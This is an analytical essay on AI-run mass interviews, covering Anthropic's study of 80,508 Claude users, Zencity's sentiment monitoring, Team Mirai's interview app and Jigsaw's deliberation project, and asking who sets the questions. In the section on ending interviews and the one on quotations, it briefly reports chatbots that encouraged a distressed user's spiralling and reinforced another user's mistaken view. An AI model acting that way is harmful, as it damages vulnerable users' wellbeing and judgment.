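# AI-Conducted Mass Interviews: Citizen Voice or Questions Set by Those in Power

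## Watching people, interviewing them, and letting them speak

In an AI-conducted mass interview, a language model, called the AI interviewer, asks hundreds or thousands of people open questions, each in a separate conversation by text or voice, and follows up on their answers. It works from an interview guide, a written list of topics, questions and rules. Its follow-up questions, called probes, ask for a reason, an example or a clarification. The commissioning body is the government, party, company or institute that orders the interviews and receives the results. Investment in the field has grown quickly, and start-ups that sell such interviews to market researchers have raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*.

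For a government, AI interviews fall between two older ways of finding out what people want. In passive sensing, it infers their wishes from data they leave behind, such as posts, complaints, movements and purchases, without asking them. Alternatively, it can wait for voice, meaning people's own attempts to change something they object to, in words and at a time they choose. Supporters think AI interviews combine the best of both. Critics answer that whoever commissions the interview still decides what people get to talk about.

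### Passive sensing in Renton, Washington

Renton was an early customer of Zencity, a company whose software gathers online comment for local governments. The Renton Reporter's *Renton uses AI tech to listen in* puts the price at about $2,000 a month. The software searches news sites and public social media posts, sorts what it finds by subject and labels it positive, negative or neutral. It leaves out private accounts, closed Facebook groups and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Staff see no names, and a map shows the place each post is about rather than where its writer was. City staff decided in advance some of what counted as comment, by choosing which sites and pages to follow and filtering out posts about politics and elections so that nobody could use the tool for those purposes.

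The police chief, Ed VanValey, gave the city council an example of how the tool had helped. In August, after the arrest of a Renton officer, Zencity emailed the city's account holders that a new post was getting attention. Over the first couple of days, the software rated 32 percent of the discussion negative and 1 percent positive, which leaves about two thirds neutral. VanValey said that easy access to the comments helped the department frame its response, and the ratings became more positive after the deputy chief put out a statement. The chief now consults Zencity after every incident or crime. He still had to read the posts to learn whether people objected to the officer, the arrest or the department's handling of it, because the score did not distinguish between them. As far as the newspaper reports, the department changed only its wording. In a similar example, the parks director had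 learned that residents discussing parks and trails do not always use the word "recreation".

Goldsmith and Swope (2026) make the best case for passive sensing in *Next Level Responsiveness*, a Harvard paper whose first author is a former mayor of Indianapolis. They rank public feedback by the effort it demands. Going to a meeting or writing a letter is high-burden, answering a poll on a phone is low-burden, and passive sensing is "no-burden" because residents do nothing they were not already doing. They point out that a typical weeknight town hall draws organised advocacy groups, people with a specific grievance, and residents who are older and richer than the city as a whole. Passive sensing runs continuously and does not depend on who is free to attend a meeting. In Los Angeles, Zencity captures about 10 million posts, comments and other engagements a month.

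That argument holds up well for phone location data or fare cards, which cover many people who never write in public, but less well for social media. People who post about city hall have chosen to take part, just as people who go to meetings have, and collecting more posts does not reduce the resulting self-selection bias. Renton's council members saw this at once, pointing out that language and digital barriers keep some residents from commenting online and that a few voices can dominate. They did not want Zencity to become the city's main source of feedback.

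Goldsmith and Swope's own showcase is mixed. Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000, learned that residents were unhappy with public transport by asking them in a representative survey. The city then subsidised an on-demand van service, and satisfaction with public transport rose by 50 percent. When a newly sworn-in council grilled the city manager about the $10 million cost, he quickly defended the service with a sentiment analysis showing continued public support.

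### What Hirschman meant by voice

Zencity's chief executive, Eyal Feder-Levy, told Goldsmith and Swope that cities will soon "hear the voice of the community on a much more regular basis". In social science, "voice" has a narrower meaning, which comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he examined what people do when a firm, organisation or state they rely on gets worse. They can leave by switching brands, resigning or moving away, which he called exit. Or they can use voice, staying and trying to change what they object to by complaining, petitioning, protesting or appealing to someone higher up.

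Exit shows up clearly in data. A manager with a good dashboard will notice a falling count of passengers or subscribers before the first angry letter arrives, but won't know why they left. People who complain give a reason, and usually make a demand as well, so the recipient knows what would settle the matter. They choose when to complain, often at a moment the recipient finds awkward, such as the week before a vote. They also address somebody in particular, who can then no longer plead ignorance. A data trace has none of these features, because people who tap a fare card aren't trying to tell the transport board anything.

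In his later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally free of burden, except where loyalty is present, while people who use voice spend time, effort and perhaps money. Voice can also be dangerous, because some organisations punish members who mention their shortcomings. Even without reprisals, complaining alone is often more trouble than any benefit a person could expect from it, so effective voice tends to need people who act together. These burdens and risks explain much of the skew in the town hall.

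But Hirschman came to think that the cost of voice can become a benefit, as when people find campaigning worthwhile in itself. The cost also shows how much people mind. An official learns much more about this from two hundred people who gave up an evening to attend than from two hundred who each clicked a button. The official may still not act on it. Fifty years on, Public Books' *Listen Closely* observes that Hirschman assumed governments and firms would heed what they heard.

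Voice and passive sensing also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because what people choose to say can become data for sensing. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Tech firms monitor city council meetings to track data center sentiment* that the start-up Hamlet has processed local governments' video recordings of tens of thousands of city council meetings and tags comments as friendly or hostile to a potential project. A resident who opposes a data centre at a meeting gives the council a reason and makes a demand. In the database, her speech becomes a tag for or against the project, and the person reading it may work for a company she has never spoken to.

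### Why interviews used to be few

An interview has elements of both watching people and letting them speak. The interviewee answers in her own words and can explain herself, which no data trace allows. But someone else decided that the conversation would take place, when, and on what subject. That is also true of opinion polls, which governments have relied on for decades. Polls, however, normally make people pick from a list of answers, and a government that wanted to hear people's own words at length could hear from very few of them.

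Researchers were already arguing about this in the 1940s. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, wrote in *The Controversy Over Detailed Interviews* (1944) that the problem of "depth" had troubled public opinion research from the beginning. Some researchers favored long, probing interviews, while others favored more objective methods that could be used on a mass scale. Lazarsfeld wanted to combine the two. According to Malherek, who has written on Lazarsfeld's market research, some in the field, such as Henry C. Link, dismissed the depth interview as having no research value.

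Each camp was partly right. A survey that gives everybody the same questions and options yields answers that a researcher can count and compare across groups and years, but the researcher has to think of the options beforehand. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight, because a survey can only find what its designers expected to find. The options can even give people ideas they did not have before. The paper imagines three respondents who give identical answers against immigration. The first has been struggling to find a flat and blames the housing shortage. The second speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues and has worked out his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third, when pressed a little, turns out to be repeating a family attitude that she has never thought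 through. The survey data would show no difference between them, but a politician who wanted to change their minds or act on their concerns would need to do something different for each.

A conversation brings out such differences, but the interviewer needs the skill to judge whether each answer is complete and word a neutral follow-up on the spot. Interview studies stayed small because they depended on this skilled labour, which a language model can now supply. Deng and colleagues report that professional interviewers charge $200 to $400 an hour, while a half-hour AI interview in their study cost about $33: $10 for the participant, $3.33 for the recruitment platform and $20 for the interview software. A budget of $5,000 therefore buys about 150 AI interviews or 30 human ones, though they completed only 24 human interviews because so many people missed their appointments. At those prices,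 ten thousand AI interviews would cost roughly $333,000. Using human interviewers would cost some $1.7 million and take 5,000 hours for the talking alone.

So far, the cheaper AI interviews seem decent. When Deng and colleagues interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, the AI interviewer matched the professionals in depth, covered more themes, and uncovered more customer needs for the same money, although people sounded more engaged with a human. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained non-expert interviewer or a small language model running on a local computer. The model asked more than twice as many questions per interview and drew out about 65 percent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a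 difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Wuttke and colleagues' interviews with 571 people in Germany brought up considerations about migration that a thorough set of standard survey questions did not capture. Groups with similar levels of support or opposition thought about the subject in markedly different ways.

*AInterviewer* (2026), a paper on a platform for such interviews, reports that proponents call the result a "middle ground". That middle ground is between depth and scale. Lazarsfeld's problem was how to get both together, and language models have gone some way towards solving it. The choice between sensing and voice depends on who starts the conversation and why, which cheaper interviews do not change by themselves.

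### A cut bus line

An invented case illustrates the difference. A transit agency stops running a bus route after 8 p.m. The route connects a housing estate with a hospital, and about 90 people a night used to take the late buses.

The planners can follow the effect in fare data, and doing so may soon take little work. The Greater Dayton Regional Transit Authority in Ohio is testing an AI tool that staff question in ordinary language. *How Dayton is using AI to accelerate transit analysis* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that the tool finished in five minutes an analysis that used to take significant manual work, and *This Ohio town is using AI to speed up transit analysis* (Planetizen, 2026) reports that it correctly determined riders' preferred ways to reach key commuter routes. In the invented city, the fare data cover everyone who taps a card, including people who would never sign anything, and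 the planners learn that 35 of the 90 riders now use another route. The other 55 no longer appear in the data. They may be getting lifts or paying for taxis, or they may have given up the evening shift, but the planners cannot tell which. They also cannot see the journeys people would make if there were a bus, because fare cards only record trips on the buses that run.

Six months later the agency commissions 3,000 AI interviews on "transport satisfaction". A hospital cleaner tells the AI interviewer that the daytime service is fine but the evenings are hard. Asked why, she explains that her shift ends at ten, there is no longer a bus, and a taxi home costs an hour's pay. The agency could not have learned this from its fare data, and she might never have written to it. But the agency chose the timing and topic of the interviews. Following the agency's guide, the interviewer asks how satisfied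 she is, so she describes a difficulty. It never asks whether the cut was a mistake or whether the agency should reverse it. She also has no way of knowing that forty other interviewees told much the same story, so she has no occasion to join forces with them.

Meanwhile, residents of the estate have organised a petition, which reaches the agency's board with 400 signatures two weeks before the budget vote. They ask for two late buses to return by the start of the winter timetable, give the hospital shifts as the reason and request a reply at the next public meeting. The board must now answer or be seen to avoid answering. But the petition lacks coverage. The organisers went round in the evenings, when the cleaner was at work, so she never heard of it. Some people who signed have not been on a bus in years. The board also cannot tell from 400 names whether the same money would do more good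 on a different route, whose passengers have nobody to organise them.

By Hirschman's standard, the interview does convey a reason, and probably a fuller one than the petition, which has a single paragraph for everyone. Whether it can also convey a demand depends on what the interview guide allows. The agency chose the moment, and the cleaner was talking to software, with no official who owed her a reply. Does the middle path share the virtues of voice, or only its form, in that people talk in their own words?

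## How a mass AI interview is run and who decides each step

Running a mass AI interview takes about ten decisions, from choosing the topic to publishing the results, and the interviewee is present for only a few of them. A study by the AI company Anthropic shows in detail how those decisions are divided. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, where people use its language model Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. At least three interviewees have put their transcripts online, so outsiders can compare some of the conversations with the published results.

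Anthropic believes its AI interview study is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. An earlier record holder, the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", reached about 60,000 people in the late 1990s. According to the newsletter essay *Compacting*, almost 400 people worked on that project for two years, while about 25 people finished Anthropic's in three months.

### The topic and the interview guide

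Anthropic chose the subject, described in its invitation as "Your vision for the future of AI". The company had both a commercial and a scientific interest in the answers, since it sells AI and says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The subject also assumes that AI has a place in the interviewee's future. People who wanted AI to have a smaller place could say so, but only within a conversation about what they wanted AI to do.

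Claude helps write the interview guides for such studies. According to Anthropic (2025), which introduced the tool after a trial with 1,250 professionals, researchers write standing instructions that contain good interviewing practice and their own hypotheses about the interviewees. Claude drafts questions and a conversation plan from the research goal, and the researchers edit the draft. For the 1,000 trial participants from the general workforce, the goal was to understand how people "integrate AI tools into their professional workflows". A guide written from that goal will contain more questions for someone who has fitted AI into their job than for someone who wants it kept out. In Anthropic's description, interviewees have no part in this stage.

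Designers also decide how much freedom the model gets during the interview. Copenhagen researchers built *AInterviewer* to keep most of the control with the designer, who divides the guide into themed sections, writes the main questions and fixes their order. The designer can have the software ask a main question word for word or let the model rephrase it, for instance to reflect something the interviewee has already said. The designer can also supply example probes, which the model may reword or replace with its own.

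As the interview proceeds, a language model makes a series of yes-or-no checks:

- Before each main question, it checks whether the interviewee has already answered it. If so, the software can rephrase the question to fit.
- Before each probe, it checks whether the interviewee has refused to answer. If so, the software moves on to a new question.
- After each probe, it checks whether there have been enough follow-ups. If so, the software again moves on.

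Other systems leave more decisions to the model. *AInterviewer* cites work by Chopra and Haaland (2023) as an example, and argues that relying on a language model for every task weakens control over the wording and order of questions. A model that is free to change the order can follow an interviewee's train of thought, so a hospital cleaner who begins with the late bus could stay on that subject. But two people may then hear the same question after quite different conversations, which makes their answers harder to compare. In both kinds of system, the designer decides how much interviewees can steer the conversation.

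Designers can also test a draft guide before interviewing real people. *AInterviewer* lets them run it on simulated interviewees, using replies that the researchers have written or that a model generates from an invented persona. This catches clumsy wording and muddled order, but is less likely to reveal that the guide leaves out what real people most want to discuss.

### The invitation

*anthropic research subject #80,508* was written by a start-up programmer who saw a pop-up in the Claude desktop app on 9 December. In its first message, the interviewer said the conversation would take 10 to 15 minutes and asked people not to share private matters such as health details. It promised that their answers would "help shape how we think about AI in everyday life". Anthropic had already told people that it might publish their answers with identifying information removed.

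Anthropic chose the week and the place, and the people it invited could accept or decline. Interviewees had therefore selected themselves twice, first by signing up for Claude and then by having the time and inclination to accept the pop-up invitation. Someone who had lost work to AI without ever using it had little chance of seeing that invitation. Anthropic cautions that the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The wider public may well differ from the 67 percent of interviewees who viewed AI positively. Interviewees came from 159 countries but were spread very unevenly, with about 23,000 in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

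The commissioning body can choose its interviewees more deliberately. For the earlier trial, Anthropic recruited through crowdwork platforms and sought out 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, because it expected their experiences to be distinctive. This guarantees a minority a share of the interviews, but only if the researchers think to recruit it.

### The questions and the probes

Two other interviewees posted their transcripts: a visual effects artist, in *Interview with Claude* (2025), and a programmer who would like to make more indie games, in *what the ai*. In all three conversations, the interviewer asked the same main questions in the same order:

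1. What had they last used an AI chatbot for?
2. If they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their lives, what would they choose?
3. When had working with AI felt like a step towards that vision?
4. Might AI develop in ways contrary to their vision or values?
5. Was there anything else that they thought Anthropic should understand?

In between, the model chose its probes. After the magic-wand question, however, it asked all three people what their wish would make possible, which suggests that the guide called for this probe. Anthropic reports that many people first talked about productivity, then named something else when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it. A white-collar worker in Colombia, for example, said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother. Without this probe, the study would presumably have counted more people as wanting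 to do better work and fewer as wanting time with their families.

Interviewees can bring up whatever they like, but the AI interviewer chooses which remarks to pursue, so their attempts to redirect the conversation only sometimes work. The visual effects artist had been losing small jobs to AI video tools, and the interviewer asked how they reconciled this with wanting an AI assistant. "I don't try to reconcile them," the artist replied, and argued that capitalism would slow AI down once AI could replace half of all jobs. The interviewer asked about that argument next. When the start-up coder explained at some length why language models would not lead to superintelligence, the interviewer acknowledged these "broader concerns" but went back to an earlier remark about writing detailed prompts.

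Its choices were sometimes at odds with its opening message, which asked people to leave out health details. Near the end, it returned to the artist's and the programmer's mentions of ADHD and asked them to say more. *AInterviewer* warns of related problems in all such systems. Because a model's output is partly random, it can steer the interview towards topics nobody intended or refer to things the interviewee never said. The platform cannot yet flag an interviewee who mentions something like self-harm, and its designers recommend it only for highly controlled settings.

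### Ending the conversation

In each of the three transcripts, Anthropic's interviewer said the interview was about halfway through just before the third main question. Later it offered a choice between one more question and finishing. People could also stop replying, although a very short interview might not count. *Compacting* reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews, more than a quarter of the total, as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Many of them were probably worthless, but the criteria Anthropic set could also have excluded a person who thought the questions missed the point and gave three curt replies.

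The final "anything else" question was the most open, and all three interviewees used it to raise something new. The start-up coder described a chatbot that had encouraged them to keep spiralling during a period of illness and stress. The interviewer then asked how AI systems could be designed to avoid such harm. The programmer warned against chatbots that flatter their users, and the interviewer thanked them and ended the interview.

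The artist asked in return what work Anthropic considered redundant and whether that included a single mother's data-entry job. No one from Anthropic was there to answer. The interviewer said that the research needed to capture exactly this kind of perspective, then ended the conversation.

Answers to this last question may also count for less in the results. According to its caption, Anthropic's main chart of concerns classifies answers to the fourth question, about developments contrary to the interviewee's vision. A worry that someone raised only at the end may therefore be missing from that chart, though it could still count in other parts of the analysis, which covered the whole interview.

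### Asking about hopes before concerns

Anthropic's central finding is that hope and worry about AI go together in the same person. The company measured five pairs of benefits and harms, such as learning from AI and losing the ability to think for oneself. The link was strongest for emotional support. People who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as average to fear becoming dependent on it.

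The order of the questions may have contributed to this pattern. Everyone first described a hope and later had to think about what would go against it. Anthropic acknowledges that this order and its sample of active users may have led people to emphasize tensions and positive views. It adds that interviewees may have put less effort into later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, reports that 97.6 percent of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1 percent about their concerns.

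But Anthropic argues that the order cannot explain everything. If it did, the link should be about equally strong for all five pairs and in every group of people. Instead, benefit and harm occurred together at 1.6 to 3.0 times the baseline rate. The link was weakest for economic gains and losses, and some pairs differed considerably between occupations. Anthropic also expected that enthusiasts might defend their favoured use of AI. But those excited about emotional support worried more about becoming too dependent than about being unable to get it.

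This last observation is good evidence, because a question about what would be contrary to their vision might have led people to talk about obstacles. The argument from unequal links is weaker, since the order of questions need not affect every subject equally. For example, people who have just talked about emotional support may easily think of dependence, which is an obvious drawback of it, while a shop owner who hopes AI will bring in more money has less reason to think next about other people's jobs. Talkative interviewees would also mention more benefits and more harms, whatever the order of the questions.

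*What do you want from AI?* reports that the link was stronger when people spoke from experience (average correlation 0.20) than when they speculated (0.07). It concludes that people learn about the drawbacks through use, though people with more experience may also have had more to say.

So Anthropic can reasonably argue that question order does not explain the whole pattern, but it cannot say how much the order does explain. Asking a random half of the interviewees about their concerns first would test this directly. *AInterviewer* can already assign people at random to interview guides that differ only in the order of their questions.

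### Turning conversations into percentages

Claude also coded the answers. According to the study's appendix, quoted in *Compacting*, Anthropic derived the categories from clusters in the answers and validated the Claude-based classifiers by hand. This gives interviewees some collective influence, because a subject that enough of them raise can become a category even if the researchers did not expect it. No interviewee could see or correct how Claude classified their own interview.

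Anthropic assigned each person one main category of hope but as many categories of concern as applied because, it explains, people tended to voice several distinct worries, 2.3 on average. The shares for hopes therefore add up to 100 percent, including the 1 percent who described no vision, while those for the thirteen main concerns add up to about 194 percent. The shares can't show whether a worry was more widespread than a hope, because the 18.8 percent who hoped for "professional excellence" includes only people for whom it was the main hope, while the 26.7 percent who worried about unreliability includes everyone who raised that concern.

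The choice of rule can change a result a great deal, even without sorting errors. Learning and growth was the main hope of 8.4 percent of people, but Anthropic found that 33 percent substantively discussed learning as a benefit somewhere in the interview. The share for unreliability rose from 26.7 to 37 percent in the same way, although the definitions were not quite identical. A newspaper could truthfully report that one user in twelve wants AI for learning or that one in three values it for learning, depending on which chart it used.

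Coding can also produce data on topics the interviewer never asked about. A second report on the same interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), used Claude to infer people's occupations, career stages and fears for their own jobs from their answers. Claude could infer a career stage for about half of them, and those early in their careers were more worried about losing their jobs to AI. The report warns that these inferences could be wrong and that the results depend on what people happened to mention, so it recommends checking them with structured surveys that ask directly. Interviewees had agreed to the use of their answers for research, but many probably did not expect a conversation about their vision for AI to become data on the labour market.

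### Choosing quotations and publishing the results

Claude picked representative quotations, and Anthropic's staff checked them for details that might identify someone. The company also removed the names of other AI products. Interviewees had talked about AI in general, and the visual effects artist had named several video tools when explaining why work had become scarce. Anthropic kept Claude's name in both praise and complaints, including one from a user who said Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of problems in their family. The redactions keep Anthropic from publicising its competitors' failings, but they also remove information that a consumer group or regulator would want.

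The results appeared as a report with charts and a "Quote Wall" that readers can filter by region, hope or concern. For the earlier trial, Anthropic released all the transcripts with the participants' consent, so other researchers can recode them and check whether they get the same results. The release also carries a risk that participants could be identified. *AInterviewer* cites a 2026 paper by Tianshi Li on using AI agents to re-identify people in that dataset.

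Interviewees in the December study had little control over what happened after their interviews. Anthropic set the data rules for those sessions, which allow it to store the interviews for up to five years and use them to improve its models. It may send each person one email with the published findings. The start-up coder has a record of the conversation only because they saved a copy, as the conversation did not appear in their chat history.

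For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it will publish people's answers, or share them with outside researchers and journalists, according to choices they make during the session. The same rules allow it to link several interviews with the same person and combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, which moves the interview closer to passive sensing.

In the December study, the decisions divided as follows:

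| Step | Who decided | What the interviewee could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Interview guide | Anthropic's researchers, with drafting by Claude | Nothing |
| Invitation | Anthropic chose the group, week and place | Whether to take part |
| Main questions and their order | The guide | How to answer, and whether to dispute the premise |
| Probes | Claude, following the guide | Could raise new subjects, which Claude might or might not pursue |
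| Ending | The guide and Claude | Could stop early or add a final point |
| Exclusions | Anthropic | Could avoid exclusion by answering seriously and at some length |
| Coding | Claude, under Anthropic's rules | Nothing individually, but common answers could shape the categories |
| Quotations | Claude, then Anthropic's staff | Nothing after the interview |
| Report and publication | Anthropic | Could publish their own transcript if they had saved it |

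## The case that AI interviews give more people a voice

A supporter of AI interviews can accept that the commissioning body makes most of the decisions and still think the interviews make politics fairer. The usual alternative is to wait for people to speak up, and those who do are richer and better educated than those who stay silent. The political scientist Sidney Verba used this fact to defend opinion surveys in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). He asked what American democracy would be like without surveys, and argued that they help officials find people who would otherwise be invisible to them.

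### Who speaks up unprompted

Verba argues that democracy requires officials to give equal consideration to every citizen's needs and preferences. To do that, officials have to know what those are, and much of what they know comes from people who write letters, work on campaigns, donate or protest. These activities take money, time and skill. In Verba's data, about 90 percent of people with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave public presentations, compared with around 5 percent of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. Verba's own profession benefited from such skills in 1995, when a congressman tried to end National Science Foundation support for the social sciences and academics saved it by writing letters.

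Verba thought it was sometimes acceptable for officials to hear less from one group than another. In his survey, Americans with the strongest pro-choice views outnumbered those with the strongest pro-life views by two to one, and were three times as likely to have a college education. Yet pro-life activists did more of the protesting about abortion because they cared about it so intensely. Abortion accounted for 58 percent of their political activity, compared with 11 percent for the pro-choice group, who were active on many subjects. Officials who hear more from the pro-life side learn how strongly it feels, and Verba thought it reasonable for them to give that some weight.

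Government benefits were different. Verba compared people on Social Security, which mostly pays pensions, with people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. The poor families were more than twice as likely to have had serious trouble meeting basic health, housing and food needs in the past year. But three times as many Social Security recipients had taken political action over their programme, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organisation concerned with it. Verba argued that the poor families cared just as much about their benefits but lacked the money and skills to campaign for them.

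This complicates the idea that the effort people make to be heard shows how much they care. If a hospital cleaner misses a public meeting because she is at work, we can't infer from her absence how much she cares.

A good survey can reach her. Random sampling gives each citizen an equal chance of selection, and interviewers keep calling people who are hard to reach, including those with unlisted numbers who would rather not take part. Surveys can also check the claims of organisations that say they speak for a group. Polls had shown, for example, that half of Cuban Americans disagreed with a leading Cuban American organisation that wanted to isolate Cuba. Verba knew that surveys were imperfect and that refusal rates in major academic surveys had risen to between 25 and 30 percent, but he still thought surveys gave a better cross-section of the public than any form of political activity.

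### What a conversation adds to a survey

However, Verba complained that closed-question polls provide "low-grade information" and that many people have no opinion on a policy until a pollster asks for one.

Studies before Verba's had found that voters and non-voters gave similar answers to standard policy questions, which suggested that it hardly mattered who took part. Verba and his colleagues looked at more demanding kinds of political activity and found much larger differences between active and inactive citizens in their economic circumstances, their need for government help and the issues that moved them to act. A researcher who had asked only for views on a list of policies could have concluded that inactive citizens had nothing different to say.

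An AI interviewer can ask people who don't usually speak up what is on their minds. It can also ask for their reasons, which is how Wuttke and colleagues distinguished between Germans who gave the same survey answers about immigration. And it can ask about what interviewees know best. Verba pointed out that people may know little about balancing the federal budget, but they know better than anyone whether they could pay for necessities last year. A tick-box survey can establish that someone fell behind on the rent, but in an interview that person can explain that their employer changed their shifts at short notice and they lost their childcare.

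Supporters also expect interviewees to learn as they talk. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who have written a book on AI and democracy, describe an AI interviewer in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026). It guides voters through a subject, answers their questions and sometimes challenges their thinking, so they don't need to spend hours becoming policy experts first. Sanders and Schneier call this "a deliberative reasoning process that scales" and contrast it with polls that politicians use for short-term tactics. If they are right, interviews would help with Verba's problem of people who form an opinion only because a pollster asks for one. Someone who has never heard of a bill could ask what it does before saying what she thinks of it.

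This is an attractive idea, but Sanders and Schneier do not measure what voters learned. "Deliberative" is also a generous term for a conversation between one person and software, because people who deliberate together have to answer others who disagree and who will live with the same decision. An interviewer that explains a bill and challenges people's opinions might also move them towards the position of the party that configured it.

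Verba's case for equality also requires a random sample, but many AI interviews are open to anyone who clicks on a link. Such interviews may produce much better information than a poll, but the participants select themselves, as they do at a town hall. Verba also valued surveys because taking part required almost no resources, whereas explaining oneself in writing for half an hour takes time and some confidence with words. Voice interviews, in the person's own language and at any hour, would remove some of that burden. The strongest case is therefore for interviews with a random sample, designed so that people who find writing hard can take part.

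### Team Mirai's AI Interview app

The best-known political use of AI interviews comes from Japan. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and finished fifth of 56 candidates. He then founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025. The party won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026, with only about 2,600 registered members, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026).

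Anno uses AI to gather and digest the views of very many people, which he calls broad listening, as a counterpart to broadcasting. In an interview in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), he said he wanted to involve many people in making policy, get detailed opinions from each of them and turn those opinions into something politicians could use. Team Mirai's AI Interview app is mainly meant to help get those detailed opinions. The party sets up the interviewer for a topic and posts an invitation on social media.

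Schneier and Sanders describe one session about a bill to reduce the number of seats in the Diet. The AI interviewer asked whether the person agreed with the reduction, then why they felt it would bring parliament closer to the popular will. It then tested their view against a different reform, which would change the number of seats filled by proportional representation. The person replied about two dozen times over forty minutes, whereas a yes-or-no poll would have recorded one answer.

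By 7 December 2025, the app's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totaling about 5,000 hours. Interviews about the bill on the size of the Diet took up nearly a third of that time. Team Mirai publishes each session anonymously, so journalists or opponents can read what people told the party. Few politicians let outsiders see their constituents' letters, and parties often keep their polling private.

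Those totals give an average of about 37 minutes per interview. Yet Schneier and Sanders, who looked through the published sessions, report that most conversations are short and that some lack sincerity or substance. A minority of very long interviews could explain the high average. If three quarters of the interviews lasted ten minutes, for instance, the rest would have to average nearly two hours.

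A likelier explanation is that some of the 5,000 hours were not spent talking. In the consultation on the size of the Diet, people and the interviewer exchanged more than 36,000 messages in roughly 1,600 hours, or one every two to three minutes. In the forty-minute session, messages came every 50 seconds, assuming the interviewer wrote about as often as the person did. At that pace, 36,000 messages would take about 500 hours. The total on the dashboard may include time when people left the page open and walked away, though some people may also have typed slowly or thought hard about their replies. There may also have been fewer people than interviews, because one person could give an interview on each of the fifteen topics.

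In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier put total use of the app at about 8,000 hours. That was 3,000 more than a little over three months earlier, and the period included an election campaign. They did not update the number of interviews. Larger figures in the press, such as the nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions that The Star reports, are for a separate chatbot that explains the party's policies and takes suggestions.

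### Anno's answer to the charge of bias

The app's users are unlikely to resemble the Japanese public. *Debugging democracy* (2026) reports that Anno uses his social media accounts to ask for feedback and direct his followers to the interviews. People who have never heard of him will probably not see the link. The paper also describes the party's base as mostly younger, urban professionals.

Anno acknowledged to Schneier and Sanders that the people who use his tools may be a self-selecting part of the population, and that the AI may give an incomplete or slanted picture of what they said. He therefore treats the interviews as a way to find out what range of views exists, including views he would not have come across himself, rather than as votes.

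This is a good but incomplete answer. A politician needs to hear a sound argument only once. If one nurse explains that a proposed rule would leave her ward short-staffed at night, the problem exists whether or not the other interviewees are typical of Japan. An unrepresentative group of 8,000 people can raise many more such points than a representative group of 20. A party also has more freedom than a public agency to start with its own followers, since nobody expects it to serve every citizen equally.

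But Anno's defence differs from Verba's. Verba wanted officials to know how needs are distributed across the whole public, which requires counting. Anno can learn from a list of views that some families cannot afford childcare, but not whether there are ten thousand of them or a million. Because users choose to take part, the list may also entirely miss the problems of people who never open the app, and collecting more views from the same kind of user won't reveal the gap. Anno can reasonably use the app to improve a policy, but he would need a proper sample to learn whom the policy leaves out.

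### We the People

An American project, We the People, took more care over whom it included. The Napolitan Institute (2025), founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, planned it for the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence and brought together more than 2,400 Americans to discuss freedom and equality. It included five people from every congressional district. That makes 2,175 people across the 435 voting districts, so some districts presumably contributed more, unless the total included people from elsewhere.

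*Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a poll in which an AI chatbot let people keep talking about whatever was on their minds. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, participants also responded to one another's ideas and voted on propositions that AI had generated from all their conversations. This addresses one weakness of Team Mirai's interviews, in which each person reasons alone. Jigsaw presents the method as a way to combine "the breadth of polls with the depth of focus groups".

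The conversations took 2,700 hours and produced 1.6 million words, or a little over an hour and about 670 words per person. That is roughly the length of a newspaper column, and far more than a poll would collect.

Interviewing equal numbers from each district prevents big cities or politically active states from dominating. That alone does not ensure a fair share of poorer or less educated people, which was Verba's concern, because the five people chosen in a district could all be people who enjoy political discussion. Neither organisation explained in its announcement how it chose the participants. This omission matters because, as Verba noted, survey researchers reject quota samples, which leave too much choice over who fills each place.

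The organisers' own figures are favourable. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94 percent of participants felt represented in the conversation, and 89 percent believed that such a process ensures more Americans are heard and understood. Jigsaw reports that nearly 80 percent felt they understood other people's views better, even where they disagreed. This gives some support to the claim that people learn as they take part, though they may have learned more from reading one another's ideas than from the chatbot.

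Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Albergotti that 40 percent of people said they felt heard by fellow Americans before the conversation, and 68 percent said so an hour or so later. Green suggested that this sense of participation might be the thing to build on, since feeling heard is a human need that no online service currently meets.

A rise of 28 percentage points is large, but Jigsaw was evaluating its own project. Green mentioned no comparison group, such as people who spent the hour filling in an ordinary questionnaire or talking to a stranger. Participants could also guess which answer the organisers hoped for. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate how much of the increase may have come from the conversation and how much from a pleasant hour of attention.

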